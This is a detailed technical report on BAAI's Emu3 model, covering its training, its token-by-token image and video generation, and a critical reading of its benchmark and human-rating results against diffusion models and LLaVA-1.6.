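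The probability of a 720×720 picture is the product of about 8,100 token probabilities, so small changes to each one compound. Take β = 0.1 for illustration. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If every token of the preferred picture becomes 0.1% more likely and every token of the rejected one 0.1% less likely, the loss falls to about 0.18. The loss also doesn't distinguish between good and bad parts of a picture. Three people may have rejected a picture because of one malformed hand, but training lowers the probability of the whole picture, including the parts that looked fine.

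BAAI combined the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss with the ordinary next-token loss. The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected outputs, so it can fall even while both become less likely. The next-token loss probably guards against that. In BAAI's tests, DPO improved human ratings but slightly lowered most automatic scores.

BAAI applied DPO to images without new mathematics, which supports its argument that methods for language models carry over once everything is a token. Developers can also train diffusion models on human preferences, but they have to adapt the DPO formula more because a diffusion model doesn't directly give the probability of a finished picture.

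### Post-training for interpretation

In the other branch, BAAI started again from the pre-trained model and trained it on images followed by text, mixed with text-only data. The loss excluded the vision tokens, so the model learned only to produce the text. BAAI then taught it to follow instructions using a selection of questions and answers about images from the data of LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the LLaVA family.

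In this last step, BAAI kept images between 512×512 and 1024×1024 pixels at their original size and resized the rest. This keeps small print in documents more legible, but a 1024×1024 image takes up 16,384 vision tokens.

### How far it is one model

The two branches produced two models, which BAAI's *Emu3* repository lists as Emu3-Chat for interpretation and Emu3-Gen for generation. According to Hugging Face's documentation, users should load the correct one for their task. The page for BAAI's *Emu3-Chat* holds 34 GB of files, the size of 8.5 billion parameters at four bytes each, so Emu3-Chat is a full copy of the network with its own weights rather than a small add-on.

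BAAI's code also separates the tasks. Generation mode accepts only text and returns an error if the user supplies an image. Interpretation mode requires exactly one image for each question. A user therefore cannot give Emu3-Gen a photograph to edit or ask Emu3-Chat to illustrate its answer.

BAAI also released Emu3-Stage1, a model from before the split. According to a later version of the *Emu3* README, Emu3-Chat and Emu3-Gen came out in September 2024, and Emu3-Stage1, the "image pretrained model", followed in October. The files of BAAI's *Emu3-Stage1* (2024) date from 21 October, the day of the launch that Xinhua reported. This single set of weights can caption images and generate 512×512 pictures, which shows that one network can learn both tasks from one training run, at least for still images.

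The preprint's headline comparison with SDXL and LLaVA-1.6 uses two models that BAAI fine-tuned separately, one for generation and one for interpretation. No single set of weights beat both rivals. It remains unclear how much a model would lose at one task if BAAI fine-tuned it for both.

Emu3 delivers most of the benefit of a unified model for a developer who wants to maintain one codebase, one training method and one kind of hardware setup. Releasing several fine-tuned versions of one base model is normal practice with language models too. But another attraction of a unified model is that it could combine image generation with image understanding: it could draw a diagram, detect a wrong label and fix it. The released versions of Emu3, like SDXL and LLaVA, can do this only if someone passes pictures from one model to the other.

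Emu3's video abilities are harder for outsiders to check than its image abilities. BAAI provides code for generating and interpreting images with the models it lists, but its only video code is for the tokenizer. Hugging Face's documentation for *Emu3* also gives a default limit of 9,216 tokens, which is enough for one 720×720 image but far too few for a five-second video.

### Generating a picture token by token

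To generate a picture, BAAI's software writes out the beginning of a training sequence, with the user's prompt as the caption, and stops just before the first vision token. Emu3 then continues the sequence. Each step goes like this:

1. The transformer computes a score for each of the 184,622 tokens.
2. The software adjusts the scores so that they follow the prompt more strongly, a technique called guidance.
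3. It removes every token that is not allowed at this position.
4. It keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and picks one at random, according to their probabilities.
5. It appends that token to the sequence and starts again.

Step 3 guarantees that the picture has the right shape. The decoding code (BAAI, 2024) allows only a row-end marker at the end of a row and only vision tokens inside one. A picture with h rows and w columns of vision tokens therefore takes (w + 1) · h + 3 tokens, including the three end markers. A 720×720-pixel picture has a 90×90 grid and takes 8,193 tokens.

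Guidance comes from diffusion models. The transformer runs twice at every step, once with the user's prompt and once with a "negative" prompt that lists unwanted qualities, such as "lowres" and "bad hands". The software combines the two results for each token:

score = log p_neg + g · (log p_user − log p_neg)

With g = 1, this is the ordinary prediction. Higher values favour tokens that the user's prompt makes more likely than the negative prompt does. Suppose two tokens both have a log-probability of −2 under the user's prompt, but the first has −4 under the negative prompt and the second has −2. With g = 3, their scores become 2 and −2, so the first token is about 55 times as likely as the second.

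The model card for *Emu3*-Gen sets g to 3, limits sampling to the top 2,048 tokens, and adds the words "masterpiece, film grained, best quality" to the user's prompt. For its benchmarks, BAAI used stronger guidance, with g at 5.0 or 5.5, and kept the top 16,384 tokens. Running the released model with its default settings therefore doesn't reproduce the benchmark conditions.

### Why generation is slow

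Teng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Jacobi-Denoising Decoding for Accelerating Autoregressive Text-to-image Generation*, timed Emu3 on 100 prompts using an A100, a data-centre GPU. One picture took 375 seconds on average, with 8,193 steps of about 46 milliseconds each. BAAI's formula gives the same number of steps for a 720×720 image.

Generation is slow because the steps have to happen one after another, though no single step is especially slow. At each step the GPU has to fetch billions of parameters from memory to produce one token, and most of its computing power sits idle. Training avoids this problem because the whole picture already exists, so the transformer can compute its predictions for all positions in a single pass. Diffusion models also largely avoid it because they can manage with tens of steps, though each step involves more work.

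Emu3's tokenizer also slows generation. Teng and colleagues timed Lumina-mGPT, another token-based image generator, at 89 seconds per picture. Its steps took 38 milliseconds each, almost as long as Emu3's, but it needed only 2,357 of them because its tokenizer uses fewer tokens for a picture of similar size. Emu3's small patches preserve more detail but require more steps.

At the same speed per step, a five-second video would take more than an hour and a half on one such GPU. Without further optimisation, it would probably take even longer, since attention slows down as the sequence grows. Other researchers have since found ways to produce several tokens at once. Teng and colleagues cut the time for a picture to 148 seconds, and *ZipAR* (2024) reduced the number of steps by up to 91%.

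### Extending a video

Emu3 continues a video by taking the existing clip's tokens as context and predicting the tokens that follow. This requires no added mechanism, whereas a diffusion model that generates a whole clip from noise at once needs an added way to condition on earlier frames. In BAAI's examples, Emu3 received two seconds of video at 24 frames a second and generated the next two seconds, with people and animals continuing their movements.

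The process can then repeat, starting from the newest frames. The preprint says that videos can be "infinitely extended", but the longest extension it reports adds eight seconds to a two-second clip. At 512×512 pixels, those ten seconds take about 250,000 tokens, almost twice what the context can hold, so by the end the model can no longer draw on the opening frames. If a car leaves the shot and returns six seconds later, the context no longer includes the frames that showed its colour. Errors can also build up, because each new piece starts from generated frames rather than real ones. BAAI shows these extensions as examples and gives no score for how accurate the predictions are.

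The generated videos also pass through two more networks. One reduces flicker. BAAI built it from the part of Stable Video Diffusion that compresses and reconstructs frames, and trained it to recover the original clips from the tokenizer's imperfect reconstructions. The other enlarges the video by a factor of four. Neither network generates a video from noise, so Emu3 remains a next-token model in the sense that matters most to BAAI's argument. But BAAI computed its video benchmark scores on the processed clips, so the scores don't measure the transformer's output alone.

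## Benchmark scores against specialised models

The main chart in the *Emu3* preprint compares the model with three specialised models, SDXL for images, OpenSora 1.2 for video and LLaVA-1.6 for interpretation. Emu3 scores higher than all three. The chart's image scores are human ratings, but BAAI's automated tests, run in 2024, also included four image benchmarks.

The detailed scores are more mixed. Emu3 clearly beats SDXL on long prompts, but on short prompts it does so only if another model rewrites them first. Its lead in video comes from the amount of motion in its clips. In interpretation, it leads by 0.4 points out of 100.

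### GenEval and the rewritten prompts

GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether an image generator draws what a short prompt describes. Its 553 prompts were built from templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]". An object detector finds the objects in each picture. To check a colour, the software crops the picture to the object, paints the background grey and has a CLIP model choose among the colour names. A picture scores 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise, so a picture for "a photo of a purple suitcase and an orange pizza" scores 0 if the two colours are swapped. The overall score is the average of the scores on six tasks.

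Emu3 scores 0.66 in BAAI's main results table, compared with 0.55 for SDXL, 0.67 for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and 0.74 for Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). But BAAI measured Emu3's 0.66 using prompts that GPT-4V had expanded into longer descriptions. With the original prompts, Emu3 scores 0.54, according to the appendix.

| Task | SDXL | Emu3, original prompts | Emu3, expanded prompts | DALL-E 3, expanded prompts | SD3 |
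|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Counting (2 to 4) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Colour of one object | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Relative position | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

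About three quarters of the improvement comes from two tasks, relative position and the colours of two objects. A rewriter can turn "a dog right of a teddy bear" into several sentences that place the dog on the right side of the picture and the bear on the left, so the image model has less to infer.

BAAI defends expanding the prompts because Emu3 learned mostly from long synthetic captions, so very short prompts don't reflect what it can do. OpenAI had also expanded prompts for DALL-E 3. This is reasonable for judging a product, since a developer can put a rewriter in front of any image generator, but it is a weaker basis for saying that Emu3 beats SDXL, whose prompts were not expanded. On the original prompts, the two models score about the same. BAAI generated four pictures per prompt, which I estimate gives the overall score a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02, so neither 0.54 against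 0.55 nor 0.66 against 0.67 is a meaningful difference.

The same problem affects BAAI's claim to have beaten Transfusion, Meta's hybrid of next-token prediction and diffusion. Transfusion scored 0.63 without expanded prompts, which is below Emu3's 0.66 with them but well above its 0.54 without them. BAAI's claim to have beaten earlier token-based models doesn't depend on the rewriter, because Chameleon scored 0.39 and LlamaGen 0.32, both far below 0.54.

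#### Rewriting helps diffusion models too

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how much rewriting prompts helps other generators. They used expanded GenEval prompts from the developers of another model, Bagel, and also had people judge every picture.

| Model | GenEval, original prompts | GenEval, expanded prompts | People's verdict, original | People's verdict, expanded |
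|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 53.5 | not tested | 56.6 | not tested |
| SD3 Medium | 69.8 | 79.2 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 82.5 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 79.6 | 73.1 | 95.3 |

The scores here are percentages, so Emu3's are 54 without prompt rewriting and 66 with it. Rewriting raised SD3 Medium's score by 9 points and FLUX.1-dev's by 17, compared with 12 for Emu3. *PromptSMC* (2026) also found that rewriting prompts before generation raised GenEval scores for a diffusion-type model. The benefit is therefore not limited to models trained on tokens. When both models use rewritten prompts, SD3 Medium leads Emu3 by about 13 points, although the two teams used different rewriters.

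Human judgments improved along with the automatic scores, so rewriting the prompts makes the images better and doesn't just raise the detector's scores. It is unclear whether rewriting would help SDXL, which Kamath and colleagues left out of this part because its developers had not trained it with rewritten prompts.

#### How far to trust GenEval

When GenEval was new, its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 83% of pictures, close to the 88% on which the annotators agreed with each other. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgements on pictures from eight models and found that GenEval has since become less reliable. Its score was lower than the human one by 3 points for SDXL, 5 for SD3 Medium, 10 for FLUX.1-dev and almost 18 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

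The detector is the main cause. Its developers trained it on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above or with chairs and people around them. When a recent model generates a picture of only a dining table, the detector may miss it. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and accepted 190 of them.

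These errors mostly lower the scores of newer models, so Emu3's pictures may be somewhat better than its scores of 0.54 and 0.66 suggest. Kamath and colleagues did not test Emu3, so the size of any correction is unknown. A correction would also raise the scores of SD3 and FLUX.1-dev.

### Long prompts, attributes and realism

DPG-Bench provides the best automated evidence of how well Emu3 generates images. Its prompts are already long and detailed, so BAAI did not need a prompt rewriter. For each prompt, a separate model, mPLUG-large, answers a list of questions about the generated image, such as whether an object is present and has the right material.

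| Model | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63.18 |
| PixArt-alpha | 71.11 |
| SDXL | 74.65 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 80.54 |
| Emu3 | 80.60 |
| Emu3 after DPO | 81.60 |
| DALL-E 3 | 83.50 |
| SD3 Medium | 84.08 |
| Playground v3 | 87.04 |

Emu3 beats SDXL by 6 points on this benchmark, or by 7 after fine-tuning on human preferences (DPO). It does best on questions about relations between objects, where the DPO version scores 90.6, level with DALL-E 3 and 10 points above SD3 Medium. All the other models in the table use diffusion, and three of them have higher overall scores than Emu3.

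Part of SDXL's deficit may come from its CLIP text encoders rather than from diffusion, because they cut off prompts after 77 tokens. DALL-E 3 and SD3 also use a larger language model, Flan-T5-XXL, and score much higher. But PixArt-alpha uses Flan-T5-XXL too and scores below SDXL, so the text encoder can't fully explain the results. The benchmark also suits Emu3, which was trained on captions of similar length to the benchmark's prompts. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples in which DPG-Bench's automatic scores differ from people's ratings, so small differences between models mean little here too.

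T2I-CompBench tests whether a model attaches attributes to the right objects, for instance in "a red book and a yellow vase". BAAI reported scores for three of its categories. It generated ten pictures per prompt and scored them with BLIP-VQA, a question-answering model.

| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.637 | 0.541 | 0.564 |
| Emu3, original prompts | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.618 |
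| Emu3, expanded prompts | 0.791 | 0.585 | 0.742 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.811 | 0.675 | 0.807 |

Emu3's ranking against SDXL again depends on whether the rewriter expands the prompts. With the original prompts, Emu3 scores higher than SDXL only on texture. With expanded prompts, it scores higher on all three measures, though still below DALL-E 3.

In the last image test, BAAI generated pictures from 30,000 COCO captions and compared them with real photographs using FID, the measure on which CM3Leon had set a record in 2023. Emu3 scored 12.8, where lower is better. This was much better than Chameleon (26.74), but worse than every diffusion model with a reported figure, including the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (9.93) and PixArt-alpha (7.32). It was also slightly worse than BAAI's first Emu (11.6).

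BAAI nevertheless lists this test among those on which Emu3 outperforms SDXL. The preprint gives no FID for SDXL, so the claim rests on narrow leads in two CLIP scores. Emu3 scored 0.313 to SDXL's 0.310 on CLIP-T, which compares the picture with the caption, and 0.689 to 0.674 on CLIP-I, which compares the picture with the real photograph. Ghosh and colleagues also found that CLIP-based scores match human judgements less well than GenEval does when a prompt involves counting or positions.

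Emu3's poor FID doesn't necessarily mean its pictures are poor. FID doesn't take the prompt into account and here measures only how closely the generated images resemble COCO's everyday snapshots, such as a photo of a cluttered kitchen. BAAI, however, selected its training images for visual appeal. A model that gives every kitchen dramatic lighting will produce images less like COCO's, even if most people would prefer them.

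### What preference training did to the scores

Almost every automatic image score got worse after DPO:

| Measure | Emu3 | Emu3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| CLIP-I | 0.689 | 0.680 |
| CLIP-T | 0.313 | 0.312 |
| GenEval, expanded prompts | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| T2I-CompBench colour, expanded prompts | 0.791 | 0.754 |
| T2I-CompBench shape, expanded prompts | 0.585 | 0.571 |
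| T2I-CompBench texture, expanded prompts | 0.742 | 0.716 |
| DPG-Bench | 80.60 | 81.60 |

BAAI's explanation is that the people who chose between pictures cared mostly about overall beauty, which these benchmarks don't measure. The large rise in FID fits this, since more polished pictures would differ more from ordinary photographs. After DPO, people rated the pictures higher on both looks and fidelity to the prompt.

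The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because BAAI tested the first version at 512×512 pixels and the DPO version at 720×720, and resolution alone could affect several of these scores. The 0.02 drop on GenEval could also be chance.

Even so, people preferred the version with the worse FID, which suggests that small differences in automatic scores do not reliably indicate differences in quality.

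### Video

For video, BAAI used VBench, which gives a total score out of 100. In *VBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2023) divided video quality into 16 dimensions, with about 100 prompts for each. Seven cover qualities of the video itself, such as flicker and smooth motion, and nine cover whether it matches the prompt. For each dimension, they checked that the automatic ranking of four models agreed with people's choices between pairs of videos.

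The *Emu3* preprint compares Emu3 with 13 other models. Emu3 came fifth of the 14. These are its scores next to OpenSora 1.2 and the four models that beat it:

| Model | Total | Dynamic degree | Human action | Multiple objects | Spatial relationship | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSora 1.2 | 79.76 | 42.39 | 91.20 | 51.83 | 68.56 | 42.44 |
| Emu3 | 80.96 | 79.27 | 77.71 | 44.64 | 68.73 | 37.11 |
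| T2V-Turbo | 81.01 | 49.17 | 95.20 | 54.65 | 38.67 | 55.58 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.61 | 70.97 | 99.40 | 62.11 | 66.35 | 53.20 |
| Kling (July 2024) | 81.85 | 46.94 | 93.40 | 68.05 | 73.03 | 50.86 |
| Gen-3 | 82.32 | 60.14 | 96.40 | 53.64 | 65.09 | 54.57 |

Emu3 scored lower than Kling, from Kuaishou, and Gen-3, from the American company Runway, though some press coverage wrongly credited it with beating them. BAAI itself wrote that Emu3 "falls short" of both. Emu3 also scored lower than two open models, CogVideoX-5B and T2V-Turbo, but was only 0.05 points behind T2V-Turbo.

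#### Why motion matters so much

Emu3 had the highest dynamic degree of all 14 models, meaning the largest share of videos that were not essentially still. Software estimates how far pixels move between frames and averages the largest 5% of the movements to decide whether a clip counts as moving. Huang and colleagues added the measure because some models produced almost frozen clips even when the prompt described movement, and these clips scored well for consistency since they show little flicker.

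The published weights show how much this contributes to Emu3's total. VBench gives the seven quality dimensions together four times the weight of the nine prompt-related ones. Within the quality group, dynamic degree counts half as much as each of the others. One point of dynamic degree therefore adds

0.8 × 0.5 / 6.5 ≈ 0.062 points

to the total. Emu3 leads OpenSora 1.2 by 36.9 points on dynamic degree, worth about 2.3 points in the total, while its overall lead is only 1.2. If the two models' clips had moved equally often and nothing else had changed, OpenSora would have won by about one point.

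Huang and colleagues found that models with more motion tend to lose consistency. Emu3 produced a lot of movement but lost little consistency. Among the 14 models, it ranked third for background consistency (97.69) and fifth for motion smoothness (98.93), although it came only eleventh for keeping the subject's appearance constant (95.32). Combining that much movement with fairly stable video is a real achievement for a model that generates videos token by token, though the flicker-reducing network that processed the clips before scoring may deserve part of the credit.

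#### Weak on human actions

Emu3's score for human action was the lowest in the table, 8.5 points below the next-lowest model, Pika. Each prompt in this test describes a person doing one of 100 activities, and the test measures whether a video classifier recognises the activity from 16 frames. Emu3 failed in more than a fifth of cases. It was also second from the bottom for scenes, a test of whether a requested setting, such as an ocean, appears.

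These weaknesses lower Emu3's total score only slightly. Each point in human action adds only about 0.02 to the total, so matching OpenSora in that category would have added 0.3. The human-action score is more useful than the total for someone who mainly wants clips of people cooking or playing the violin.

Short prompts may again be part of the reason. BAAI describes a prompt rewriter for two of its image tests but mentions none for VBench. VBench's public leaderboard lists a later diffusion model, Wan2.2, both with and without expanded prompts. Expansion raised its human-action score from 83.4 to 96.4, its scene score from 34.4 to 56.8 and its total from 82.61 to 84.23. If Emu3 was given the short prompts, a similar gain of 1.6 points would have put it above Gen-3, provided Gen-3 gained nothing from expansion, but nobody has published that test.

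Huang and colleagues' first round of tests included CogVideo, a token-based model from 2022, although according to the preprint every other publicly comparable video model used diffusion. The token-based approach had advanced considerably by Emu3, which scored 60 for visual appeal, 45 for multiple objects and 69 for spatial relationships, against CogVideo's 38, 18 and 18. Their human action scores were almost the same, at 78.2 for CogVideo and 77.7 for Emu3. Two models are too few to establish whether token-based generators have particular difficulty with human action.

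BAAI's table leaves out five of the 16 dimensions, including flicker and image quality, so readers cannot recompute Emu3's total or see how it scored on those five.

### Interpreting images

For interpretation, the *Emu3* preprint charts an average over twelve benchmarks and shows Emu3 ahead of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6. The individual scores come from a longer table:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Emu3 | LLaVA-1.6 | Difference |
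|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | reading text in images | 68.7 | 53.2 | +15.5 |
| ChartQA* | questions about charts | 68.6 | 54.8 | +13.8 |
| SEED-Bench | multiple-choice questions about pictures | 68.2 | 64.7 | +3.5 |
| AI2D* | school science diagrams | 70.0 | 66.6 | +3.4 |
| TextVQA | questions about text in photographs | 64.7 | 64.9 | −0.2 |
| RealWorldQA | practical questions about everyday scenes | 57.4 | 57.8 | −0.4 |
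| POPE | whether the model reports objects that aren't there | 85.2 | 86.5 | −1.3 |
| MMMU | university-level problems with images | 31.6 | 35.1 | −3.5 |
| GQA* | visual reasoning in several steps | 60.3 | 64.2 | −3.9 |
| VQAv2* | questions about photographs | 75.1 | 81.8 | −6.7 |
| MM-Vet | open questions that combine several skills | 37.2 | 43.9 | −6.7 |
| MMBench | a broad range of skills, multiple choice | 58.5 | 67.4 | −8.9 |
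| Average | | 62.1 | 61.7 | +0.4 |

An asterisk means both models had trained on images from the benchmark's training set. OCRBench is scored out of 1,000, so its scores are divided by ten here.

Emu3 has a higher average score than LLaVA-1.6, but it scores higher on only four benchmarks and lower on eight. It leads by a total of 36.2 points on those four and trails by a total of 31.6 on the other eight. OCRBench and ChartQA account for 29.3 of the 36.2 points. Removing either benchmark would put LLaVA-1.6 ahead on average, by 1.0 point without OCRBench or 0.8 without ChartQA.

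There is no particular reason to value a point on every benchmark equally, as this kind of average does. On these numbers, Emu3 is the better choice for extracting figures from scanned reports, and LLaVA-1.6 is better for general questions about holiday photographs.

BAAI's full table has three benchmarks besides these twelve, and Emu3 scores higher on all of them: ScienceQA (89.2 against 70.2), DocVQA (76.3 against 74.4) and InfoVQA (43.8 against 37.1). With all fifteen, Emu3 would average 63.7 against 61.5, so BAAI doesn't seem to have picked the twelve to flatter Emu3. Only Emu3 had trained on images from the training sets of ScienceQA and InfoVQA, so leaving those two out made the comparison fairer.

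Such training is legitimate, since the test questions use different images, but it makes a benchmark easier. A model trained on thousands of similar charts has learned the kind of answer the test requires. On the eight benchmarks, out of twelve, where neither model had this advantage, Emu3 averages 58.9 and LLaVA-1.6 averages 59.2, effectively a tie.

#### Where the differences may come from

Emu3 does well on text and charts, where critics of discrete tokens expect such tokens to lose detail. Its tokenizer preserved enough lettering for Emu3 to beat a system with a CLIP encoder by a wide margin on OCRBench. The charts and text-rich images in its training data probably helped too, as did instruction data from LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model than LLaVA-1.6.

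Emu3 trails LLaVA-1.6 most on tests that need broad knowledge and flexible language. LLaVA-1.6 is built on Vicuna, a language model that already had both, while Emu3 started from random weights. A weaker command of language would explain the gap, but the preprint reports no text-only tests that could confirm this. Neither model scores far above chance on MMMU, where most questions offer about four answers.

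Emu3 was the first model to match LLaVA-1.6 without a pretrained language model or an image encoder. The strongest other model without an image encoder was EVE, which Emu3's project lead, Xinlong Wang, also worked on. Emu3 outscored EVE on six of their eight shared benchmarks, including SEED-Bench by 11.4 points and MMBench by 6.2, but scored lower on VQAv2 and GQA. Unlike Emu3, EVE started from a pretrained language model, Vicuna, and cannot generate images.

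### Rivals, data and computing power

The headline result depends heavily on which rivals are chosen. BAAI's own tables show diffusion models newer than SDXL ahead of Emu3. Its tables of automated scores don't include FLUX.1-dev, which came out in August 2024, or LLaVA-OneVision, although BAAI used part of LLaVA-OneVision's training data. ByteDance's *Goku* (2025), which uses rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion, soon reached 0.76 on GenEval, 83.65 on DPG-Bench and 84.85 on VBench.

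BAAI also took most of its rivals' image scores from earlier papers instead of running the models itself. This is common practice, and at least one of the scores is close to what others have measured. BAAI quoted 0.55 for SDXL on GenEval, and Kamath and colleagues got 0.535. But each team chooses its own settings, such as guidance strength, and can tune them for its own model.

A deeper problem is that scores vary as much among models that share a method as between models that use different ones. On GenEval, three generations of Stable Diffusion, all diffusion models, scored 0.43, 0.55 and 0.74. The token-based models LlamaGen, Chameleon and Emu3 scored 0.32, 0.39 and 0.54 on the original prompts. If better data, larger networks and more careful training can raise a diffusion model's score by 0.31, Emu3's 0.11 lead over SDXL with rewritten prompts is very weak evidence about next-token prediction,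 even ignoring the rewriter's effect.

Emu3's training data probably gave it an advantage over SDXL. Emu3 learned from detailed synthetic captions, and OpenAI had already credited better captions for much of DALL-E 3's improvement. A diffusion model trained on BAAI's captions might have improved just as much. Emu3 may also have needed far more computing power to reach SDXL's level, but BAAI hasn't disclosed how much it used. None of the benchmarks takes generation speed into account, and slow generation is one of Emu3's main weaknesses.

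Whatever data and computing power BAAI needed, Emu3's 80.6 on DPG-Bench, its near-tie with LLaVA-1.6 and its place among the better video models of its year are hard to reconcile with the view that a model which only predicts tokens will always generate and interpret images poorly. Before Emu3, a sceptic could cite Chameleon to support that view.

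## Human ratings and tests by outside groups

BAAI's main chart for images compares Emu3 and SDXL on human ratings. BAAI collected 100 prompts from users, and three people rated the results for each prompt on visual quality and on how well the image followed the prompt. BAAI combined the two ratings into one weighted score and reported results for English and Chinese prompts. According to the *Emu3* preprint, Emu3 scored higher than SDXL and about the same as two commercial generators, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v5.2.

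### What 100 prompts can show

If two models are equally good and people pick the better picture for each of 100 prompts, chance alone can move one model's share of wins by about 10 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098). A result of 55 to 45 would therefore be weak evidence that one model is better, while 60 to 40 would be just about convincing.

BAAI used scores instead of wins, but the problem is similar. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100 across prompts, the average difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. Having three voters evens out their individual tastes but doesn't add prompts. Emu3 could therefore be several points better or worse than DALL-E 3 and still be rated "on par".

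BAAI describes the study in one short paragraph of the preprint. It doesn't say who the voters were, how much they agreed, whether they knew which model had made each picture, or how it weighted the two qualities. The weights can decide the ranking. For example, model A might score 80 for looks and 60 for following the prompt, while model B scores 65 and 72. With equal weights, A wins by 70 to 68.5, but if following the prompt counts for 70%, B wins by 69.9 to 66.

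For *LMM4LMM* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people rated pictures that 24 models made from 2,100 prompts. Kandinsky-3 did very well on visual quality and poorly on matching the prompt, while NOVA showed the opposite pattern.

Other developers have run more thorough studies. For *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's raters compared images from five sets of prompts side by side, with model names hidden and positions shuffled. Meta used 3,700 prompts and five raters per sample to test an image generator also called *Emu* but unrelated to BAAI's. With 3,700 prompts, the 10-point margin of error shrinks to less than 2 points.

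### Why people preferred the DPO version

People gave Emu3 higher ratings after DPO, although most of its automatic scores fell. BAAI attributes this to voters caring mostly about beauty. The study's design probably contributed too. The evaluation used three voters and the same two criteria as the ratings behind the DPO training pairs, so DPO had trained Emu3 for almost exactly this test.

The automatic benchmarks measure other things, such as whether each object has the right colour. With T2I-CompBench's original short prompts, DPO lowered Emu3's colour score from 0.611 to 0.551 and its texture score from 0.618 to 0.548. The drops were about half as large when GPT-4V had expanded the prompts. A short prompt leaves more for the model to decide, and DPO may have taught it to favour attractive images over literally correct ones. The DPO version might therefore suit someone who wants a striking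 poster better than someone who needs a wooden spoon next to a metal bowl.

Automatic scores are also imperfect substitutes for people's opinions. In *T2I-ReasonBench*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) had three people score each of 400 generated images and compared their scores with several automatic ones. CLIP's score had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.72 or less on every type of prompt, and as low as 0.27 on prompts about science (1 would be perfect agreement). Meta's team left FID out of its paper because it considered FID a poor guide to human judgement.

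### Copied scores and new tests

Many later papers include Emu3 in their tables, but some apparently reuse BAAI's numbers and so add no new evidence about the model. *Janus-Pro* (2025) gives Emu3 the same scores on six interpretation benchmarks as the preprint does. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the model Bagel, gives seven GenEval figures for Emu3, all identical to the ones BAAI obtained with expanded prompts.

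At least five groups ran the model themselves in 2025. Four of them tested whether it could draw things that the prompt only implies.

### Pictures that require knowledge

*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 prompts on culture, time, space and science. A typical prompt is "Einstein's favorite musical instrument", and the model has to work out that this means a violin and then draw one. GPT-4o grades each picture, with 70% of the score for showing the right thing, 20% for realism and 10% for beauty. Niu and colleagues ran every model with its default settings.

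*R2I-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 3,068 prompts that require reasoning, such as logic, arithmetic and cause and effect. GPT-4o again graded the pictures, with a separate list of questions for each prompt. Sun and colleagues wrote 800 prompts about idioms, designs that contain text, unnamed people or things, and science, and used Qwen2.5-VL as the grader.

Two of the groups also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts so that they stated the answer. All scores here are out of 100:

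| Model | WISE | WISE, rewritten | R2I-Bench | T2I-ReasonBench | T2I-ReasonBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 39 | 63 | 41 | 35.2 | 52.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 35 | 71 | 38 | 36.5 | 62.1 |
| SDXL (version 0.9) | 43 | 65 | – | – | – |
| SD3 Medium | 42 | 69 | 45 | 47.5 | 68.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 50 | 73 | – | 47.0 | 69.3 |
| DALL-E 3 | – | – | 71 | – | – |
| GPT-Image-1 | – | – | 77 | 78.7 | 81.1 |

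Emu3 was the best of the five token-based models on WISE, but eight of the ten dedicated image generators beat it. On T2I-ReasonBench, it had the second-lowest accuracy of 14 models.

These results don't support BAAI's claim that Emu3 generates better images than SDXL. On WISE, SDXL led by 4 points with the original prompts and by 2 with the rewritten ones. But the lead is small, and WISE tests knowledge more than general image quality. Default settings may also have lowered Emu3's scores, since BAAI used stronger guidance for its own benchmarks.

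Emu3 scored 30 points below DALL-E 3 on R2I-Bench, which is harder to reconcile with BAAI's finding that people rated the two about equally. The gap may be partly due to OpenAI's system expanding prompts before it generates an image. Chen and colleagues raised SD3 Medium's score from 45 to 58 by having GPT-4o rewrite its prompts. The kind of prompt also matters, because most people ask for pictures that don't require solving a puzzle, such as a castle at sunset.

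#### Knowledge is only part of the problem

Emu3 learned language from scratch, so it might have less knowledge than models with a pretrained language model or text encoder. Rewriting the prompts tests this, because GPT-4o supplies the missing knowledge. In WISE, for example, "the plant often gifted on Mother's Day" becomes "carnation". Emu3 gained 24 points with the rewritten prompts, so missing knowledge, or a failure to use it, was a large part of its difficulty. But it still trailed all the diffusion models in the table.

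In T2I-ReasonBench, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts as detailed visual descriptions, which BAAI says suit Emu3 best. With these prompts, Emu3 gained 17 points, less than SD3 Medium (21), FLUX.1-dev (22) or Janus-Pro (26).

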